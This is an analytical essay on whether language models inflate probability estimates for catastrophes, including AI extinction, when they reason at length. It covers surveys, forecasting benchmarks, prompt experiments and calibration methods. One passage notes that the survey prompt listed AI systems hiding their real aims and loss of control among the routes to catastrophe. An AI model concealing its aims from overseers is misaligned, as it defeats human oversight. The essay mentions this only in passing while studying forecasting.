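| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The models' median is about 26 times the superforecasters', partly because the tournament's questions covered only extinction and set a deadline. Nobody yet knows which group is closest to the truth.

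The researchers' answers also contain what looks like a conjunction error. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, but its median probability was higher than the median for any route. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found the same pattern and suggested that it might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific outcome might better fit people's picture of an AI disaster. Noise is a less likely explanation for the larger 2023 survey, where the means were 16.2% for any route and 19.4% for loss of control, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors.

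More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens gave 7.0%, while one priced at $16 gave 13.2%. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because the price effect was similar after Kauk adjusted for the number of reasoning tokens. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely.

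### The best estimate barely moved

Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning multiplied the estimated odds of extinction by 1.07 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.15). A model that answered 10% at medium would answer about 10.6% at maximum, with an interval from 9.9% to 11.3%. Estimates were also slightly higher with reasoning off than at medium (odds ratio 1.05), so they did not rise steadily with more reasoning. Taken together, the differences between the levels were small enough to be chance.

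Effort settings are a crude measure, because "high" at one company may mean less reasoning than "medium" at another. Kauk therefore repeated the analysis with the number of reasoning tokens each model had used:

| Change in reasoning | Best estimate | Upper end of range | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off, compared with medium | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| One level higher, within the same model | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
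| Ten times as many reasoning tokens | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

The figures are odds ratios. Going from 100 reasoning tokens to 10,000 would multiply the odds of the best estimate by about 0.98, which turns 10% into 9.8%.

This is the best evidence so far against self-inflation. It concerns the probability of the event itself, whereas most studies of reasoning length measured confidence in an answer, and it covers far more models than any of those studies. If reasoning routinely multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 100, as it does in the solar-storm chain, estimates that started at 10% would have ended above 90%.

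The researchers' survey shows why it matters that Kauk could compare each model with itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), its preprint, notes that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, but people who were already worried probably also spent more time thinking about it.

Individual models can change a lot even when the average change is near zero. If maximum reasoning took half the models from 10% to 13% and the other half from 10% to 7%, the average would stay at 10%. Kauk's statistical model gives each AI model its own usual level, but assumes that reasoning has the same effect on the log-odds of all of them. So the result rules out a large general tendency, but is little evidence of how reasoning affects any particular model.

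### Why the range widened

Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the models' 90% ranges was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning and 1.5 points lower with reasoning off. Kauk's figures imply that at medium reasoning the upper end averaged somewhat under 30% and the lower end about 2%.

Someone who believes in self-inflation could argue that the models kept 10% as their best estimate because they treated it as the accepted answer, while the disasters they thought of during reasoning raised their worst-case estimate. If so, the best estimate would be a poor measure of the effect.

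But the lower end of the range fell as the models reasoned more, and coming up with more disaster stories wouldn't explain that. Kauk describes the widening as mostly toward higher risk, which is true in percentage points, because a lower end of 2% has little room to fall. Measured in odds, the lower end moved further. When the models used ten times as many tokens, the odds at the lower end fell by 7%, while those at the upper end rose by only 4%. A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning made the models less sure in both directions. Hobor and colleagues found a similar widening on factual questions unrelated to disasters.

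The wider range may be an improvement if the models had been overconfident, but nobody can check this because the true probability is unknown.

A higher upper end could change a decision, whatever caused the increase. Someone who maximises expected value would use the best estimate and ignore the range. A more cautious person might act on the upper end, for example by supporting a pause in AI development whenever it exceeds 30%. If a model's upper end was 29% at medium effort, it would typically rise to about 32% at maximum effort, so changing the effort setting would lead the cautious person to support a pause.

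Reasoning would affect such a rule more for a remote catastrophe if it widened the range of estimates more in that case. Suppose a model's best estimate for the solar storm stays at 1 in 10 million, but reasoning raises the upper end of its range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The worst case then rises from 8,000 expected deaths to 800,000. If the odds of the upper end rose only by the factor of 1.14 that Kauk found at maximum reasoning, the worst case would rise to about 9,100. Nobody has measured which is closer to what models do.

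### A famous question with a familiar answer

The best estimate may have stayed the same because the models had already learned what people say about this question. Their training data likely includes text like the wave of headlines about the researchers' 5% figure that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes. The models also have little other evidence to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past cases give no usable base rate, because extinction from AI resembles past events far less than even the collapse of the Soviet Union did.

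Kauk found words such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers" in 18% of the models' explanations. This is a rough measure of how much the models relied on other people's estimates, because it would count a remark that researchers are working on safety and miss estimates influenced by polls that the model didn't mention. The models' median was twice the headline figure, so they weren't simply repeating it.

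A model that strongly recalls published estimates should be less likely to change its number while reasoning. For an obscure disaster, it would have to produce the number itself, so the details it generates while reasoning might affect the number more. Kauk's result could therefore be correct for AI extinction but misleading for solar storms.

The prompt also described four ways AI could cause the catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that hide their real aims. The models needed this list to choose a cause, and 88% of their answers at the default setting named loss of control. But every model therefore read about several routes to disaster before giving a number, even with reasoning switched off. If spelling out how a disaster could happen raises models' estimates, as it often raises people's, the list may already have raised the estimates without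 reasoning, leaving less room for reasoning to increase them. The list also makes the comparison with the AI researchers less exact.

Kauk didn't ask any model to write a scenario and didn't analyse the reasoning text. The survey shows how the average estimate changes when models reason more, whatever form that reasoning takes, so it can't show the effect of elaborating on a disaster.

Kauk's study also doesn't cover small probabilities, because 10% is a million times as large as the opening estimate in the solar-storm chain. For small probabilities, how researchers ask the question may matter more than the amount of reasoning. The preprint of the researchers' survey mentions an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two formats. Graduates who saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave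 much lower estimates. Kauk used a single prompt without such examples, so nobody knows whether the models would still give 10% in a different format.

### What the public replies could show

Kauk has published the raw replies, the explanations, and each model's average answer and number of reasoning tokens at each setting. Anyone could use these to check whether the average stays flat because some models' estimates rise while others' fall. The individual runs could also show whether a moderate rise in a model's average comes from one unusual answer. For example, a model that answers 10% four times and 60% once has an average of 20%.

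A researcher could also check whether reasoning changed the estimates more in answers that don't mention surveys or experts than in those that do. That would be a weak test of anchoring, because models may rely on surveys without citing them. The explanations also wouldn't show what changed an estimate, since the models wrote them after giving it.

### Other estimates of catastrophe

No known study has asked models about a rare or unfamiliar catastrophe at several levels of reasoning effort. Two informal polls by the AI company Opper, each covering 49 models, come closest to asking models to elaborate. In one, Opper asked models for a probability of catastrophe from advanced AI based on their own reasoning, with arguments on both sides, and the summary answer was 10% to 20%. In the other, Opper told models to build a mathematical model with their own inputs and ignore expert estimates, and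 the median was 21%.

The second figure is higher, as expected if constructing an estimate inflates it. But the prompts differed in several ways, and calculating an estimate is different from writing a story. Both prompts also covered a broader set of outcomes than Kauk did, including futures with extreme suffering.

Work on less famous risks suggests that models don't always lean toward the alarming answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play panels of experts and estimate quantities that human experts had already estimated, including how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was close to the human figure and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's.

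The human estimates had been public since 2019, before either model's training data ended, so publishing a figure isn't enough to make models repeat it. The two models' estimates also diverged as the question moved further from anything observed. Models might disagree just as much about an obscure catastrophe, in which case a survey like Kauk's would need to report each model separately.

Models' ranges may be less reliable than their best estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the probabilities of steps in a ransomware attack. Their answers were within 6% of human experts' on average, but they expressed uncertainty less consistently than the humans did. If that holds for extinction too, the rise in the upper end of Kauk's ranges is a less reliable finding than the flat best estimate, and so is a weaker basis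 for a cautious rule.

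## Forecasts scored against outcomes, and the corrections they support

Researchers can check forecasts about elections, wars and share prices within days or months, but they can't check whether 10% is the right probability of extinction from AI. If a model raises its estimates while reasoning, researchers can use a large set of resolved questions to test whether the increases were errors. In tests so far, asking models for scenarios has barely changed their average forecast, and none of the tests had enough rare events to check very small probabilities.

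### Prompts that ask for scenarios

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and most of the others also asked for some kind of reasoning.

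The "premortem" prompt is the closest to the solar-storm chain. The model had to imagine that the event had definitely happened and describe the chain of events that led to it, then do the same for the event not happening. Another prompt was a looser instruction to imagine scenarios of both kinds.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Change in Brier score from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | – |
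| Premortem | 46.9% | −0.008 |
| Scenarios for and against | 44.4% | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | −0.011 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Repeated Bayesian updates | 47.6% | +0.030 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the first four kinds of reasoning seemed to help a little. In the main analysis, however, only two prompts changed accuracy by more than chance would explain. The Bayesian prompt and the prompt to propose five answers and pick the best both reduced it. A simpler analysis also found that starting with the base rate helped.

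The premortem raised the average forecast by 1.6 percentage points, and the scenario prompt lowered it by 0.9. Neither is a good test of whether models talk themselves into higher probabilities, because both prompts also covered the opposite outcome. A one-sided story might have moved the forecasts further. Large rises on some questions could also have cancelled out large falls on others in these averages.

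The Bayesian prompt told models to start from historical data and revise the probability after each new piece of information. Its forecasts were 20 points from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the calculation properly. Double counting, as with the four statements about slow transformer replacement, would also make forecasts too extreme, but the researchers didn't check for it. Step-by-step reasoning produced forecasts 17 points from 50% without reducing accuracy, so moving further from 50% wasn't harmful in itself.

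### Forecasts written as fiction

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested whether models forecast better or worse when they write a story. Twelve models answered 334 Metaculus questions, with the same news articles each time. In the direct version, the model had to consider what might move its forecast up or down and then give a probability. In the narrative version, it wrote a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed the event.

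| Model | Brier score, direct | Brier score, narrative |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models were less accurate with the script, as were ten of the twelve on a further 130 questions. This doesn't show that stories raise probabilities. When writing scripts, the two Claude Sonnet models underestimated some events, giving about 50% to those that happened about 80% of the time. The prompts also differed in ways other than the fiction. The direct prompt included a request for a range before the final number, which Lu had found slightly helpful, and the narrative prompt stated that the two forecasters never got anything wrong.

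Newer models forecast better than the ones Lu tested. Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, but ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Lu's models, scored 0.117 on ForecastBench, and xAI's Grok 4.20 Preview scored 0.102 a year later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reports that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are now statistically level with superforecasters.

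The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, models on Metaculus were close to the crowd's forecast in May 2026 but still far behind professional forecasters. Neither point casts doubt on the progress from one model to the next. The newer models may be less easily misled by fiction than o3 was, but no known study has repeated the narrative test on them.

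### A base probability and separate multipliers

AuditForecast, a forecasting system built by Cao and colleagues, is designed to stop a model from choosing a probability by weighing up a page of prose. The model first decides whether a standard calculation suits the question. If one does, it searches for the inputs and runs the calculation to get a base probability. It then looks for factors the calculation leaves out, and must support each with evidence from a search. After checks for double counting, it assigns each remaining factor an odds multiplier. A program does the multiplication, so the model can't adjust the result to fit its overall impression.

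One question was whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The price stood at $296.71 overnight, so it had to rise by 1.1%. AuditForecast estimated the standard deviation of a day's movement at 1.53% and assumed that the price was equally likely to rise or fall. The required rise was 0.72 standard deviations, which gave a base probability of 23.6%. The model then found three further factors:

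| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | – | 0.308 | 23.6% |
| Stock-index futures had fallen overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 20.7% |
| The price had repeatedly passed $300 and fallen back | 0.78 | 0.204 | 17.0% |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 18.6% |

Apple didn't close above $300. Three "deep research" agents, which search widely and write long reports, had put the probability at 43%, 45% and 75%. One outcome can't show which forecast was best, but the 45% report contains a mistake. Its assumptions, a standard deviation of about 1% and a required rise of 0.7%, imply a probability of about 24%. The report instead gave 30–40%, then suggested a baseline near 50%, and settled on 45% after weighing the share's momentum against worries about the market.

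The baseline rose in that report without any new fact to justify it, much as the estimate did in the solar-storm chain. A single report doesn't show how often this happens, and the cause could be poor arithmetic rather than a persuasive story.

Besides improving GPT-5.4's Brier score on Polymarket from 0.134 to 0.123, AuditForecast beat the market's own prices, which scored 0.149 on the same 562 questions. On Kalshi, another prediction market, it improved the score from 0.1028 to 0.0870. Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, on 37 events:

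| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| No check against the base probability | 0.0817 |
| No check for shared causes | 0.0824 |
| Model combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| Model adds and subtracts percentage points | 0.0807 |

Every change made the forecasts worse, but 37 events are too few to determine how much each part contributes. If two versions differed on only one event, giving it 10% and 20%, and the event happened, their average scores would differ by 0.0046, which is almost as much as most of the differences in the table.

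Adding percentage points would be far worse for rare events, because adding one point for a mildly worrying fact turns a probability of 1 in 10 million into about 1%.

The multipliers can still be too large. Cao and colleagues had a language model compare the factors in GPT-5.4's stock forecasts with what later happened. It rated 73% of their directions correct and 66% of their sizes about right, and it rated substantially more factors overstated than understated. If the multipliers for ten separate reasons to expect a disaster were each 30% too large, the final odds would be about 14 times too high. Human extinction also has no record comparable to the price history used in the Apple calculation. When no calculation fits, AuditForecast uses the model's best qualitative estimate, so the base probability could be inflated too.

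### Reasoning effort and accuracy

Cao and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. The ordinary agent, which searches and reasons freely, did much worse at low effort. AuditForecast's accuracy changed far less across effort levels.

This counts against the view that longer thinking generally harms forecasts. If that view were right, the ordinary agent should have done best at low effort, because nothing in its design stops it from talking itself into a conclusion. But the agent could search the web, and Cao and colleagues suggest that it searches more as effort rises, so some of the improvement may have come from more evidence rather than more thought. The agent could also have inflated its smallest estimates without changing its Brier score much.

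### Writing the opposite scenario, or a number first

Hirt and Markman's baseball fans lost their bias when they explained how another team could win, so an obvious correction to try is asking a model to describe how a disaster fails to happen. The forecasting evidence for this is weak. The premortem and scenario prompts both asked for the opposite outcome. Each improved the Brier score by less than 0.01, and neither improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two prompts in a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and the combined prompt scored 0.004 worse than the control. Describing the opposite outcome seems harmless on ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that it corrects a small probability.

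A general warning seems to do even less. A prompt to be cautious of overconfidence did not change the Brier score, and the warning in OptimismBench mainly made GPT-5.4 give lower numbers on all questions.

Another possible correction is to have the model record a probability before it reasons. One prompt in the second study did this as part of a longer procedure written by superforecasters. The model first stated its odds. It then made up two or three statements that, if true, would make the event more or less likely, gave new odds for each case, and chose an overall figure. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant change in that study's main analysis. Forecasts made with it averaged 50%, while the models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

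The models gave higher probabilities after imagining conditions, so they seem to have talked themselves into the increase. But the prompt called for conditions that would either raise or lower the forecast, and it switched between odds and percentages, which may have confused the models. The result does show that writing down a first estimate isn't enough to keep the final one from rising.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a small pilot, had more encouraging results. Jhang gave models short stories containing all the figures needed to calculate a correct probability. GPT-4o mini missed the answer by 10.9 percentage points on average when it gave one estimate and by 19.3 when it gave five. When it gave one number first and then listed five in ascending order, the average of the five missed by 7.3. Qwen3-8B also did best with this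 method. Each condition had only four problems, and neither model wrote a long chain of thought between its first number and the later ones.

Carrying an earlier estimate forward has mixed effects on accuracy, even when new evidence arrives. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 models forecast the same events on successive dates, with or without a notebook of their earlier assessments. The notebook improved the Brier score for only six models, while access to research tools improved it for all 12.

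When a model forecasts a catastrophe, recording its first probability estimate would at least let readers see how much the estimate changed. But it could also make the model stick to a bad guess, since Welch and colleagues found that a model becomes almost certain to repeat an answer it has already written.

### Several estimates, or several models

In the main part of the study, Jhang compared single estimates with weighted averages of five from the same model, using models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging reduced error in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the model and the task. When told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, the open model gpt-oss-120b erred by 10.7 points more with five estimates than with one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred by 4.2 points less.

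A later experiment traced some of the harm to asking models to weight their estimates, which raised the average error by 2.8 points on one task and 2.1 on another. Ignoring the weights in the same answers changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from what the request led the models to write rather than from applying the weights. An extra error of two points is tolerable when the right answer is 50%, but it is far larger than an estimate of 1 in 10 million.

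Jhang's results give more support to asking about an event and a detailed version of it in the same prompt. In four of the six set-ups, doing so lowered the detailed version's probability relative to the plain event's by 2.3 to 3.4 points, compared with asking about them separately. This should reduce conjunction errors, but the results don't show that the estimate for the plain event becomes more accurate.

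In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 resolved Metaculus questions, read one another's reasoning and then revise their forecasts. They scored the groups by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together with the same information, revision reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve.

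The 4% gain is less certain than it looks. Its p-value of 0.017 isn't adjusted for the four kinds of group Schneider and Schramm tested, and a simple adjustment would raise it to about 0.07. The difference between mixed groups and copies is still plausible, because copies of one model probably share its mistakes. If a model tends to find its own disaster stories convincing, its copies may too. Assigning copies to opposite sides may work better, since He and colleagues found no significant entrenchment in such debates.

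### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Statistical recalibration leaves the reasoning alone and adjusts the final number, using a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. The method known as Platt scaling fits one formula to all of a model's forecasts:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

Suppose events that a model rates at 50% happen a third of the time, and events it rates at 20% happen 11% of the time. In both cases the model's odds are twice what they should be, so the formula, once fitted to these events, halves them. It would also turn a forecast of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 200,000, even though it was fitted without data on events that rare. If the model had inflated that forecast a hundredfold, as in the solar-storm chain, the corrected forecast would still be about fifty times too high.

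Isotonic regression, another standard method, replaces forecasts with a series of steps that never go down as the forecast rises. If none of the past events with forecasts in the lowest step happened, the method changes every new forecast in that step to zero, whether it started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues trained a small language model to make the correction instead. It takes the question and another model's forecast, and produces a range of probabilities whose average becomes the new forecast. They trained it on outcomes and human forecasts for 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. Its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from the older methods. But it could also learn people's errors from the human forecasts, and those errors would be hard to detect for a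 question like extinction.

Training can also use outcomes to change the forecasting model itself. In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an open model researched past events and received a reward based on its Brier score. This training improved its score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626, using a version of the Brier score for questions with several options. A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability its evidence supports, so the reward doesn't favour exaggeration. But the training used only 1,028 events, so even if each had included a 1-in-1,000 possibility, we would expect only about one of those possibilities to have come true.

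### How many questions a test of 1 in 1,000 would need

Good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration for rare events, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains for forecasts of extremes like those made about weather. Lu found that language models' forecasts below 10% looked fairly well calibrated with the direct prompt, but that range is too broad to show whether the smallest forecasts are accurate. A group of forecasts averaging 5% could look accurate even if every 0.1% forecast in it were ten times too high. No known study reports models' calibration separately for forecasts below 5%.

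The number of questions needed depends on how large an error a researcher wants to find. Suppose a model gives 1 in 1,000 to many independent events. If that figure is right, 3,000 questions should produce about three events, and there is only a 5% chance that they produce none. Larger sets can reveal smaller errors:

| Error to detect | Questions | Events expected if 1 in 1,000 is right | Events expected if it is inflated | Call it inflated at or below | Chance of detecting the error |
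|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | 3,000 | 3 | 0.03 | 0 events | 97% |
| Tenfold | 4,750 | 4.75 | 0.475 | 1 event | 92% |
| Twofold | 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 12 events | 79% |

In each row, the chance of wrongly judging a well-calibrated model to be miscalibrated is 5% or less. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the probability being tested, so the same tests for 1 in 100,000 would need a hundred times as many questions as for 1 in 1,000.

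Existing collections of forecasting questions are much too small to test forecasts of very rare events. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench rest on 57 resolved market questions and 521 questions drawn from databases. If all 578 had been about events with a 1-in-1,000 chance, most likely none would have happened.

Researchers could produce enough questions automatically. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench already generates some from sources such as Yahoo! Finance. A program could ask about unusually large one-day falls in thousands of share prices. But share prices tend to crash together, so 20,000 such questions would provide much less information than 20,000 independent ones. A model that is well calibrated on share prices could also still be badly calibrated on solar storms.

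Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, however many questions are scored. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fact that a question has been resolved can give away its answer. If a question from 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and it was scored in 2025, the answer had to be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, every question about human extinction that anyone has scored must have resolved "no". A model that always answered zero would have a perfect record, and any higher estimate would look like an error even if the danger had been real. Smaller disasters, such as power cuts caused by solar storms, avoid this problem because people survive to record them.
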